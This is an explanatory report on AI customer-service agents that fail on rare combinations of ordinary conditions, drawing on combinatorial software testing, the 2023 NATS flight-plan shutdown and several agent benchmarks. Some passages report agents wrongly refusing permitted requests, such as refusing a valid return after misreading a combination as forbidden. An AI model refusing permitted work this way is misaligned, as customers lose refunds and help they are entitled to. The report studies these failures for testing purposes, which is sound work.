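# Rare combinations of ordinary conditions as a source of AI agent failures

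## What counts as a rare combination of ordinary conditions

A customer wants to return one item from an online order. The shop shipped the order in two parcels, the customer paid in a foreign currency, and the promotion that lowered the price has since expired. Each of these conditions is common in retail, and an AI agent that handles returns may deal with each correctly many times a day. The three seldom occur in the same return, but when they do, the agent can get the refund wrong even though it would have handled every simpler version of the request correctly. Software testers call this an interaction failure, and they were looking for such failures in conventional programs long before language models existed.

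### What the agent has to work out

To refund an item from a split shipment, the agent must find the charge that paid for it. According to Amazon's *Multiple Charges for the Same Order*, the shop charges for items when it ships them, so one order can produce several charges that add up to the checkout price. The department store Macy's also charges for each parcel separately and divides the shipping cost among the parcels, according to its *Why is my order arriving in multiple shipments*. Matching refunds to charges is a technical requirement on the payment service Saferpay, where a merchant who collected a payment in parts must reference each part individually to refund it, according to *Partial Captures*.

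A refund in a foreign currency requires an exchange rate, and companies differ on which one to use. Amazon uses the rate from the purchase, while merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify use the rate on the day of the refund. In an example from Shopify's *Refunds*, a customer pays €85 for a shirt and the merchant receives $100. When the customer returns the shirt a few weeks later, refunding the €85 costs the merchant $110. The customer gets €85 back regardless of the rate. The payment company Stripe handles refunds the same way, according to its *Conversions on disputes and refunds*. So the choice of rate affects only the amount in the shop's own currency, and an agent can safely ignore it until another rule depends on that amount.

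Because of the promotion, the agent has to work out how much of the discount to take back. Suppose a customer buys one item at $60 and another at $40, the second at half price, and returns the first. Under Target's *Will I get a refund for an item purchased*, the $20 discount is spread over both items in proportion to their prices, $12 and $8, so the refund is $48. Under 24MX's *Discount Policy*, the customer loses the whole $20 discount because they no longer meet the condition of buying two, so the refund is $40. The promotion's expiry doesn't change either refund, but a search of current offers finds nothing, so the item looks like a full-price purchase to the agent.

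An invented order combines all three. A shop that keeps its books in dollars sells a coat for €90 and a pair of boots for €60, with 10% off any order worth at least $100. It charges €81 when the coat ships, with the euro at $1.15, and €54 when the boots ship two weeks later, with the euro at $1.08. After the promotion ends, the customer returns the boots. Each of the shop's rules looks clear on its own. The agent should refund the charge that paid for the item, convert at the rate of that charge, and take back the discount if the goods the customer keeps no longer reach the promotion's threshold.

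The refund depends on whether the coat, at €90, reaches $100. The second rule literally requires the exchange rate used for the boots' charge, which makes €90 worth $97.20. The coat then falls short, so the customer loses the whole €15 discount and the refund is €45. At the rate used for the coat's own charge, €90 is $103.50, so the discount stands and the refund is €54. An agent that finds no current promotion may refund €60, which is more than the customer paid for the boots. A human clerk might well think €54 is fair, but someone at the shop has to decide.

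With a single shipment there would be one charge, one rate and no dispute. If the customer had paid in dollars there would be no rate at all, and without a promotion there would be no threshold to check. The question comes up only when all three conditions hold. (A promotion that was still active would raise it too; expiry just makes the terms harder to find.)

### Agents, policies and factors

In this report, an agent is a language model that acts on a user's request by calling tools, which are functions in other software that can, for instance, look up an order or book a return. The agent works under a policy, the written rules that an organisation gives it. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies now deploy such agents to serve customers and settle disputes.

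In the retail tasks of *$\tau$-bench* (2024), the agent can read the policy but reaches the shop's databases only through tools. In one task, the agent succeeds if it makes a single return call naming the order, the item and the payment method, makes no other changes, and tells the customer two particular sums of money. The retail policy in *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The agent must deny requests that go against the policy, and it may transfer the customer to a human only when it cannot resolve the request itself. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a typical return as a sequence in which the agent authenticates the customer, looks up the order, checks that the return is eligible, and only then processes it.

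Shi and colleagues break policies down into "atomic facts", single statements that can be checked independently, such as the amount of a fee. This is a sensible way to write rules and check that none is missing, but it does not guarantee that the rules settle every case in which several apply. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Single-Policy* that real requests follow the user's goal, so one request can easily fall under several policies.

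Testers describe requests using factors and values. A factor is one way requests can differ, such as the currency of payment, and a value is one of its possible settings, such as "foreign". A combination is a set of particular values for two or more factors in the same request. A t-way combination has values for exactly t factors, so a pair is 2-way and a triple is 3-way.

In consumer law, the combination of a return and a split delivery is easy to get wrong. Under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, a customer who buys at a distance has 14 days to withdraw, and for goods ordered together but delivered separately, the period runs from receipt of the last one. If the first parcel arrives on 1 March and the last on 15 March, the customer can still return something from the first parcel on 27 March, 26 days after it came. An agent that counts from the item's own delivery date will refuse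 the return, although that method is correct for an order delivered in a single parcel.

An interaction failure, then, is a failure that appears only when two or more particular values occur together.

### The example from conventional software

The idea comes from work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, the institute's Special Publication 800-142, illustrate it with a few lines of code, which amount to this:

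```
if (pressure < 10) {
    if (volume > 300) {
        // faulty code
    } else {
        // correct code
    }
} else {
    // other code
}
```

In one example, a program reaches its faulty lines only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who tries low pressure with a volume of 200 sees nothing wrong, and neither does one who tries normal pressure with a volume of 400. Between them they have tested low pressure and high volume, but not together. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives an example that sounds less contrived, a device that fails when its altitude adjustment is 0 metres and its flow is below 2.2 litres per minute.

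Kuhn and colleagues distinguish a fault, which is a difference between the program and a correct one, from a failure, which is a wrong result. A fault may stay in the code for years without causing a failure because no input reaches it. When use of an application suddenly grows, they write, components that had run for months without trouble begin to fail, sometimes because new customers' records hold an "oddball combination of values" that had not occurred before. The program has not changed, but the growth brings in cases that earlier testing and use had missed.

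In the NIST example, a programmer can find the faulty lines of code and repair them. The analogy with agents is limited because a language model has no branch of code for split shipments in foreign currencies. A tester can observe only the failure and the values present when it happened.

### Odd, hostile and long requests

Some requests are difficult because of one unusual feature, such as a refund of €40,000 or an order from fifteen years ago, and others because they combine ordinary features in a rare way. Research on self-driving cars has terms for this difference. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) reports a distinction in which an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility, while a corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking.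 The survey covers both because the literature often swaps the terms. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Under the stricter usage it would be a corner case, since raincoats, boots and red lights are all common on a wet street.

A failure caused by a combination of conditions takes more testing to find than one caused by a single condition. If low pressure alone caused the failure in the NIST example, a tester would find it by trying every value once. Because the failure also needs high volume, the tester has to try values in pairs.

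Failures caused by hostile users are a separate category. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) compares conversations in which the task stays the same while the user's behaviour changes, and looks for avoidable decisions that the agent would not have made with a cooperative user. Replacing a difficult user with a patient one should prevent those failures. The customer with the boots is already cooperative, and the two charges and the lapsed discount would still be there however patient the customer was. One failure in that paper's list is a borderline case. A user reveals a request bit by bit, or words it differently from the policy, and the agent wrongly infers that the requested combination is forbidden and refuses it. The user's manner triggers the failure, but the mistake is about a combination, so it could reasonably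 be classified either way.

The effect of length is harder to separate, since a request with more conditions usually takes more words. Liu and colleagues, who tested chatbots on requests that involve several policies, call a failure composition-induced when the chatbot answers every single-clause version correctly but fails on the combined one, which is much how testers define an interaction failure. To check whether length might be the real cause, they compared combined requests of different lengths and found nearly the same error rate in the shortest quarter (29.25%) as in the longest (30.65%). But this check compares combined requests only with one another, so it cannot rule out some effect of length in the step from one policy to two. That limit matters because *Aegis* (2025) found that models which applied a rule correctly in isolation had more trouble when extra information surrounded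 it. A tester can separate the two effects by padding a simple return request with harmless detail until it is as long as the difficult one. If the agent handles the padded request correctly and still fails on the difficult one, length is a poor explanation.

### A return described by ten factors

The table below breaks return requests into ten factors with three values each, so a tester can count the possible requests and vary them. These factors alone allow 59,049 different requests. Each request concerns one item from a larger order.

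| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | single | split | partly delivered |
| Currency | home | foreign | foreign with a changed rate |
| Promotion | none | expired | active |
| Payment | card | gift card | mixed |
| Item | ordinary | bundle | final sale |
| Return window | inside | last day | past |
| Customer | guest | member | business |
| Reason | changed mind | defective | wrong item |
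| Remedy | refund | exchange | store credit |
| Earlier adjustment | none | partial refund | goodwill credit |

An order is "partly delivered" when at least one parcel is still on its way. A bundle is a set of goods sold at one price, and a final-sale item is one that the shop sold as non-returnable. "Mixed" payment combines a card with a gift card. The last factor is whether the shop has already given something back on the same order, as a partial refund or a goodwill credit, which is money offered as an apology. An agent that overlooks this may compensate the customer twice.

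Reading the codes from top to bottom gives each request a row of ten digits. A return with a split shipment, a foreign currency, an expired promotion and 0 for everything else is 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0. The coat and boots request has a 2 in second place because the exchange rate changed between the two charges. The digits are labels and do not measure difficulty. A guest is coded 0 but may be harder for an agent to handle than a member, because there is no account to check the request against.

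Some of these factors simplify quantities that vary more finely. The return window is a number of days, and exchange rates move continuously. Kuhn and colleagues note that testers must reduce such quantities to a few distinct values before they can combine them. Choosing those values takes judgement. "Last day" is a separate value because rules about deadlines tend to go wrong at the boundary, and a table with only "inside" and "past" could miss that. The promotion factor is too crude for some real shops. Amazon's *Buy with Prime refunds with promotions* includes the case of a customer who buys three pairs of shoes at $150 each, gets the third at half price, and also uses a 10% coupon. The discounts come to $120, or $40 a pair, so returning one pair brings back $110. Amazon has worked out this combination of two promotions in advance, but the table has no value for it, and a shop that allows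 such stacking would have to add one.

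## Why the combinations cannot all be tested

The ten factors in the return table have three values each, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 complete requests. In general, k factors with v values each allow v^k complete requests.

There are far fewer smaller combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors and 3 × 3 = 9 ways to give them values, which makes 405 pairs. In general, k factors with v values each have C(k,t) · v^t t-way combinations, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. The return table therefore has 120 × 27 = 3,240 triples and 210 × 81 = 17,010 four-way combinations.

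The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of factors, and the number of triples with the cube. The number of complete requests grows much faster, because each added factor triples it. If the shop adds two factors, such as the customer's language and the country of delivery, the number of pairs rises from 405 to 594, while the number of complete requests rises from 59,049 to 531,441.

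### What it would cost to run them all

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 tasks for agents, measured 189 seconds and $0.63 per task with Claude Opus 4.6, and 137 seconds and $0.54 with GPT 5.4. The cost of customer service tests varies more widely. A simulated conversation in *τ²-Bench* cost about $0.145 with the older GPT-4.1, while 50 airline tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) cost $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, or $3.61 each. The table below assumes that each test takes three minutes and costs $0.60, and that the tests run once each, one after another.

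| Factors (three values each) | Pairs | Triples | Complete requests | Time to run every request | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 405 | 3,240 | 59,049 | 123 days | $35,000 |
| 12 | 594 | 5,940 | 531,441 | 3 years | $319,000 |
| 20 | 1,710 | 30,780 | 3.5 billion | 20,000 years | $2.1 billion |

A large shop could afford to run all 59,049 requests, which would take about 30 hours with a hundred tests running at once. Agents don't always handle the same request the same way, so Ye and colleagues run each task three times. Running every request three times would still cost only about $106,000.

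Writing the tests is likely to cost more than running them. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates customer-service tasks automatically for about $2.50 each, and at that price the whole table would cost $148,000. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated physical settings, reports that each good task costs $1 to $10 and takes one to two hours, partly because its pipeline makes about thirteen attempts for every task it keeps. A template could fill in the facts of a return more cheaply, but someone would still have to decide the right refund, which isn't always obvious, as the coat and boots show. At five minutes a request, one person would need nearly three years for these decisions alone.

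The shop would also have to repeat much of this testing whenever it changed the model, the policy or a tool. Ten factors is a low count for real requests. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) lists typos, dialect, emotional language and unstated assumptions among the ways users' writing varies, and the return table includes none of these. With twenty factors, no plausible fall in prices would make a complete test affordable. Longer tasks cost even more to test. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where agents work at a computer's command line, models average 94 minutes and $48.40 per task.

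Conventional software can't be tested in every combination of conditions either, even though each test takes very little time. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a manufacturing system with 20 controls of ten settings each, which allow 10^20 combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

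### Rare one at a time, frequent together

Leaving rare combinations untested can be a problem because a shop that handles many requests may still encounter them regularly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of a shop's return requests involve a split shipment, 4% a foreign currency and 10% an expired promotion. If the three conditions are independent, they occur together in 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.0002 of requests, or 1 in 5,000. A shop with 100,000 return requests a month would get about 20 such cases each month.

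A pilot of 1,000 requests would probably include none, since the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or about 18%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the shop would need a pilot of about 15,000 requests.

Twenty doubtful refunds a month may not worry a shop of that size, but they come from only one of many combinations. Suppose that each of the ten factors takes an unusual value in 10% of requests, again independently. Then 35% of requests have no unusual value, 39% have one and 19% have two. The remaining 7%, or 7,000 requests a month, have three or more. Yet any given three factors are all unusual in only 1 request out of 1,000.

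Particular combinations of values are rarer still. If every factor has two unusual values, each found in 5% of requests, there are 120 × 8 = 960 triples of unusual values, and each occurs in 1 in 8,000 requests. A manager could reasonably decide that any one of them is too rare to bother with, but if the agent gets 24 of them wrong, it will mishandle about 300 requests a month.

Rare cases may also contain more than their share of mistakes. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei cite NASA research in which rarely executed code could have over 100 times as many faults per line as frequently executed code. Although a language model has no rarely executed lines in that sense, the policy it works under may well have clauses that staff seldom apply and have never had reason to correct.

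### When conditions are not independent

Multiplying frequencies gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent, and in a shop they often aren't. Suppose the shop fills foreign orders from two warehouses, so that half of its foreign-currency returns come from split shipments. The two conditions then occur together in 2% of requests, ten times the 0.2% that multiplication gives. If expired promotions are still independent of both, the shop gets 200 cases of the full combination a month instead of 20. It would get no such cases if it offered promotions only in its home currency.

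The three frequencies alone are compatible with anything from no cases to 4,000 a month, which is the 4% of requests that involve a foreign currency. The estimate that 7% of requests have three or more unusual values is just as uncertain. Ten factors that are each unusual 10% of the time average one unusual value per request, but the average would be the same whether every request had exactly one or a third of requests had three and the rest had none.

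*Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds simulations for self-driving cars from dashcam videos, reports that different kinds of rarity often occur together. Roadworks, for example, can bring unusual objects such as cones and arrow boards, a lane layout that contradicts the map, and workers who direct traffic by hand. Rare conditions in returns may also coincide after a big November sale, when warehouses split more orders and promotions lapse soon after purchase, and a pilot run in April would miss these combinations.

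Other combinations cannot occur. Under the EU rule described earlier, the period for withdrawing from an order starts when the customer receives the last parcel, so in a shop that follows this rule, a partly delivered order cannot be past its return window. Testers call such a statement a constraint. This one removes 6,561 of the 59,049 requests, or a ninth, which is far too few to change the argument.

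Counting combinations in the shop's order records is better than multiplying, but a combination's absence from the records is weak evidence that it never occurs. If it does not appear in n independent requests, its true frequency could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. A combination missing from 1,000 records could therefore still occur 300 times a month.

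### Longer pilots and larger test sets

Running the shop's pilot for longer would mostly repeat situations the agent has already met, because customers, not the tester, choose what it sees. If a tester picked every value at random with equal chances, 1 request in 27 would combine a split shipment, a foreign currency and an expired promotion, compared with 1 in 5,000 in the shop's own traffic.

Developers of self-driving cars face this problem too. *Dash2Sim* notes that each additional hour of fleet driving records mostly common scenarios, so rare events become increasingly expensive to collect. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the problem to the combination of rare safety-critical events and driving environments that vary in many ways. These cars still faced seemingly endless unlikely dangerous situations after millions of test miles on public roads.

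More traffic helps less when combinations are larger or their values are rarer. If each unusual value occurs in 5% of requests, as above, a month of 100,000 requests will contain nearly all of the 960 unusual triples. But there are also 3,360 four-way combinations of unusual values, each occurring in 1 in 160,000 requests, and more than half of them will not appear that month. They may matter less than one would expect from their number, because a few factors are enough to trigger most failures in conventional software. But some values are much rarer than 5%. Three conditions that each occur in 1% of requests coincide once in a million requests, or about once every ten months at this shop.

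Even when a combination comes up, the shop may learn nothing from it. A customer who receives €45 instead of €54 may not notice, and unless someone checks the refund, the shop records the case as a success. After ten months the shop may also have replaced the model or rewritten the policy, so an early success is evidence about an agent it no longer uses.

Writing more tests by hand has a different weakness, which is that people tend to test the situations that occur to them. A combination that nobody considered when drafting the policy is unlikely to occur to them when they draft the tests. Keren and colleagues argue that the usual method, in which an author first invents a customer's story and then works out which tools the agent should call, covers only a narrow part of what agents do. They reversed the order with a program that generates thousands of plausible sequences of tool calls,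 picks a varied selection, and has a language model write a customer's story to fit each one.

They applied this to the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* and kept the number of tasks about the same. The new tasks required more than twice as many distinct combinations of tools, so the old set had been narrow for its size. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from between 82% and 94% to between 28% and 61%. The program also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading records to the database, so the wider coverage cannot explain the whole drop. The count of tool combinations is better evidence that the old set was narrow.

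Even when a program generates the combinations, testers still have to choose among them. For the telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench*, a program combines small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, from 15 groups. This produces 2,285 tasks, of which the standard benchmark uses 114, or about one in twenty.

### The flight plan of 28 August 2023

One failure in conventional software shows how little a long record without failures can prove. On 28 August 2023, the system that NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, uses to process flight plans shut down after receiving a single plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, according to NATS's preliminary report (2023). An independent panel appointed by the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million (CAA, *Independent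 Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*, 2024).

The flight plan was valid. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, accepted it, added waypoints along the route as it normally does, and sent it on. The NATS software then had to extract the part of the route over the UK. It found the entry point, but the exit point was one Eurocontrol had added, so it was not in the plan the airline had filed. The software moved on to later waypoints until it reached one whose code, DVL, appeared in the filed plan. This waypoint was Deauville in France, but the DVL in the filed plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

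The flight now seemed to leave the UK before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and stopped, to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and stopped too, less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period.

In its final report, NATS lists six conditions that had to hold together:

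1. The route contained two waypoints with the same name.
2. Both were outside UK airspace, one on each side of it.
3. One of them was near the point where the flight left UK airspace.
4. The filed plan included the first of the two.
5. The filed plan left out the second.
6. The filed plan also left out the actual exit point.

If any one of these conditions had been absent, the system would have processed the plan normally. None of them is alarming by itself. The CAA panel mentions an estimate that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another, and a flight plan does not have to include the exit point. The conditions were also not independent, since a flight from the western United States to Paris can easily pass near both places called DVL. The same service had previously flown slightly different routes without trouble.

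The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018. If those plans are treated as independent trials, the record is still compatible with one failure per 5 million plans. At about 3 million plans a year, that rate would mean a shutdown about every 20 months.

The record of 15 million plans is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because it includes several years of traffic through an earlier version of the software that did not have the same weakness. In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version would have set the plan aside for manual handling and carried on. The supplier substantially rewrote the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check needed to do this.

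NATS says it could not feasibly test every combination, so it used large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans instead. It describes this combination as extremely difficult to predict. That is fair for the full set of six conditions, but the underlying danger was known. NATS's design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the supplier missed that rule when it wrote the code. The panel said it would have expected both companies to check the finished software against the design, and recommended that NATS review how it does this. A test of the duplicate-waypoint rule might have exposed the fault, but only if the filed plan used in the test also left out the exit point.

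## How agents fail on conditions they handle one at a time

Engineers at NATS could trace their shutdown to a missing check in the code, but an agent's wrong refund rarely has such a clear cause. Researchers instead compare how a model handles a combined request with how it handles simpler versions, or look for the step where a task went wrong. Sometimes the policy is at fault because its rules don't settle a case, as with the coat and boots. But agents also make several kinds of mistakes when the rules do settle the case.

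### Following one rule and dropping another

A man writes to a shop's AI agent about boots his wife ordered. He asks how long they have to return them and requests a refund to his own card. The shop's policy lets the agent explain the return window to anyone, but only the buyer can start a refund. The agent should answer the question and tell him that his wife has to request the refund. It can fail by refusing both requests or granting both, even if it would handle each one correctly on its own.

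To study this kind of failure, Liu and colleagues began with 1,000 exchanges from chatbots that a company had already put into service. Human annotators noted how many rules applied to each request and whether the response was wrong.

| Rules that applied | Exchanges | Wrong responses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear rule | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

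Requests under more than one rule made up 47.6% of the exchanges and 79.3% of the errors, and were about three times as likely to go wrong. They may have been harder for other reasons, and the audit doesn't prove that the rules interacted. If each rule carried an independent 9.4% risk, a request with three rules would fail 26% of the time and one with four rules 33%. The published figures don't include the average number of rules per request, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

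A controlled experiment avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional companies in 30 industries, with 882 rules in total. Their program, COPAL, looks for rules that could plausibly apply to the same request and has a language model write that request. It also records what a correct response must include and what it must avoid. This produced 900 combined requests, nearly all involving two or three rules. For each one, the researchers also generated simpler versions that kept the company and topic but involved only one of the rules. In the boots example, one version would cover only the return window and the other only the refund.

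The five models tested had error rates between 2.42% and 4.15% on the single-rule versions and between 15.89% and 49.33% on the combined requests. Depending on the model, between 13.56% and 43.33% of combined requests failed even though the model had answered every simpler version correctly.

Four more models answered only the combined requests, and the error rate for all nine was 33.1%. The requests fall into four patterns, according to how the rules affect each other. The return examples in the table below are invented.

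| What the agent must do | Return example | Average error, nine models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the permitted part and leave out the rest | A customer asks for the refund amount and for legal advice about the seller | 28% | 13% |
| Check a condition before helping | A customer wants an order's details before proving that the order is theirs | 41% | 18% |
| Give some details and withhold others | Someone returning a gift asks about its refund and who paid for it | 34% | 13% |
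| Pass the request to someone else | A husband asks for the refund on his wife's order | 34% | 22% |

Checking a condition before answering was the hardest pattern for seven of the nine models. The error rate was 55.2% on requests designed to draw out an answer before the check. In a typical failure, the model handled one part of the task correctly but got another wrong. In one case, a chatbot correctly reported the status of a customer's baggage but also confirmed sensitive payment details. In another, it continued with a refund that a passenger's spouse had started, instead of verifying the passenger and sending the case to staff.

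### Whether the errors simply add up

The models failed on combined requests more often than their single-rule error rates would predict. Some increase is expected, since each additional rule adds another chance of error. The highest single-rule error rate for any of the five models was 4.15%. If a model made errors independently at that rate on three rules, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − (1 − 0.0415)³, or about 12%. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, failed on 15.89% of combined requests. The 12% estimate is already generous, because many of the requests involved only two rules. At the average single-rule error rate of 2.98%, three rules would give a failure rate of 8.7%, while the average for the combined requests was 31.11%.

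A control test supports the same conclusion. The models had little trouble following several rules at once when no rule changed how they should apply another. Their error rate on these requests was 1.33%.

The number of rules also made almost no difference within the main test. Models failed on 31.36% of requests with two rules and 31.09% of those with three. If they made mistakes on each rule independently, the second rate would be much higher than the first. These results don't show that a third rule never matters, because COPAL builds each request around one main conflict, and a third rule doesn't necessarily add more conflict.

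### How far the COPAL figures can be trusted

The companies were invented, and the chatbots had no tools and could only write replies. An agent that can look up an order might avoid some of these mistakes, but it could also act on a mistake, for example by issuing a wrong refund. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine.

The score also depends on the judge. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each response with the record of what it should include and avoid. On 200 responses that people had also labelled, it missed 30.4% of the errors but rarely marked a correct response as wrong, which suggests the published error rates are too low. But when other models judged a sample of the same responses, the overall error rate ranged from 33% to 70%. GPT-5.5 gave the highest rate. It caught every error in the human-labelled set but also rejected 45% of the correct responses. The ranking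 of the tested models changed much less from judge to judge than their error rates did.

The largest reservation is that the program told the model writing the requests to make each rule easy on its own while tempting the chatbot to satisfy one and miss another. Liu and colleagues measured how much this mattered by removing parts of the method and testing two models on the resulting requests. The error rate was 31.94% with the full method and 4.03% when the writing model chose the combinations itself, working only from the companies' rules. The lower rate is no worse than the single-rule rates.

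Most plausible combinations may cause no trouble. In conventional software, too, most pairs of settings work and a few do not. The experiment shows that models fail on particular combinations of rules they can follow separately, and that a deliberate search finds many of these combinations. It does not measure what share of a shop's own requests will fail. The audit has a weaker design but is more relevant to that question, because its requests came from real customers. The researchers also tried COPAL on public chatbots run by the cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook and judged 44 of 90 responses wrong, but the program had again chosen requests that were meant to be difficult.

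### Exceptions to exceptions

Suppose a shop does not take back final-sale items. Defective items are an exception, but this exception ends when the return window closes. Business customers can return anything at any time under their contracts. The shop should therefore accept a final-sale item if this is true:

(the item is defective AND the return is in time) OR the customer is a business

A business customer who changes their mind about a final-sale item after the window has closed should get a refund. An agent could easily refuse the refund by treating the last rule as an extension of the exception for defects, when that rule is a separate ground for a refund.

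*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests models on rules with this structure, using an invented law on spacecraft crews. A crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rejected this person in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age.

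In March 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft questions correctly. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed questions ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. If the runs were independent, the chance of a correct answer on any one run was probably below 4.2%. Taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped. GPT-5.4 answered all 68 questions correctly, so models of the time were capable of answering them.

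In April, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 correctly. The model's name, the prompt and the test program had not changed, and its developer, Anthropic, had not announced a new version. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than before, dropping from 62 correct answers to 60. GPT-5.4 made two mistakes on 58 questions about construction insurance in March, and none in April on an enlarged set of 74. A shop that tests its agent once could therefore be wrong within weeks about which combinations the agent fails on, even if the shop changed nothing.

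Simpson and colleagues also tried to correct the March failures with a better prompt. They told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. This advice was accurate, and wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but wrong approvals rose from none to 20. For example, the model accepted applicants with 499 flight hours and granted the age exemption on orbital missions, where the law withdraws it. Correct answers fell from 61 to 44. In a shop, similar advice might stop the agent from refusing the business customer but lead it to accept late returns from everyone else. This was only one prompt, and others may work better, but anyone who repairs a prompt after a failure should also rerun the cases that used to pass.

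Simpson and colleagues propose having a conventional program make the decision instead of the language model. A model translates the written rules into logical formulas, people test the formulas, and the program applies them to each case. The program answered all 225 benchmark questions correctly, including the spacecraft and insurance ones. That score is weak evidence of how well the system reads a policy, because the expected answers came from the same formal rules the program ran. A more demanding test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, where a language model first had to extract the facts from text. The system got 900 right (94.8%), compared with 871 (91.8%) for Sonnet 4.6 alone.

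All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, the company that develops this program and is trying it out in UK immigration work, so they have a commercial interest in showing that language models are unreliable at such decisions. They published their questions and results, and withdrew one of their claims against GPT-5.4 when they could not reproduce it.

Models also struggled with exceptions in a separate set of tests. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 96 written scenarios, each of which required five rules from a pool of 200. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with their step-by-step reasoning modes switched off where possible. Models applied rules with exceptions correctly 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of rule, though the highest rate was only 42.7%.

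### Losing the result of an earlier rule

In other cases, the agent applies each rule correctly but to out-of-date facts. Suppose a customer pays for a €100 order with €60 from a card and €40 from a gift card. The shop's policy is to refund the card first, up to the amount charged to it, and then the gift card. After the customer complains about late delivery, the shop refunds €50 to the card. The customer then returns an item worth €30. Only €10 can still be refunded to the card, so the other €20 should go to the gift card. An agent that remembers the rule but starts from the original €60 will try to refund the whole €30 to the card.

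Yu and colleagues found that scores fell sharply when one conclusion depended on another. On a scale of 0 to 100, models averaged 68.1 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps, 40.0 when it had three and 31.2 when it had four. Every scenario required five rules, so the drop was not due to a larger number of rules. Scenarios in which one conclusion fed several later steps were no harder than the rest. With only 96 scenarios, the groups are small, but scores also fell as more of the rules depended on earlier conclusions, from 68.1 with none to 28.0 with three.

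Even among answers that cited all five required rules, 74.9% had an error in connecting the steps. Models earned only 14.2% of the points for following the reference chain of reasoning. That measure is harsh, because an answer got either all of the points or none and a model might reach the right conclusion by another route. But models also scored only 36.3% on the consistency of the final answer. Reasoning modes were mostly off, so these results may understate what the same models can do.

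*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) tested newer models under conditions closer to an agent's work. The models could search files and run code to solve 240 tasks in areas such as tax, procurement and database management, but had to find the relevant facts and rules themselves. A wrong final answer scored zero, and a right one scored up to 100, depending on the reasoning behind it. The 11 models' scores ranged from 26.97 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 55.29 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

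The average for all 11 was 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules and 23.6 on tasks with at least 14. It also fell from 62.3 to 26.4 as the longest chain of dependent rules grew from at most one link to at least five. These figures are weaker evidence about dependence than the *RuleWeaver* ones, because tasks with long chains generally had more rules as well. Runs longer than 30 minutes also scored zero, which could have lowered the scores on large tasks.

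The subject also made a large difference. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.89 on tax tasks, which averaged 12 rules, but 26.92 on procurement tasks, which averaged nine. The number of rules in a policy is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will misapply them.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models after giving them the correct rules and the connections between them. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only from 55.29 to 60.43. Without this help, more than half of its failures had started when it chose the wrong rules, so many of those tasks would apparently have failed at a later step even with the right ones.

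For example, one task is set in a game where a protective ward blocks the first attack and is then used up. Qwen3.8 Flash found this rule but treated the ward as still active after the first attack. The mistake carried through the later events and led to a wrong answer after 57 steps. GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the ward and solved the task in 34 steps. The ward is like the €50 already refunded to the customer's card, because in both cases an earlier event changed a fact that was true at the start.

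### Acting on the first reading of a request

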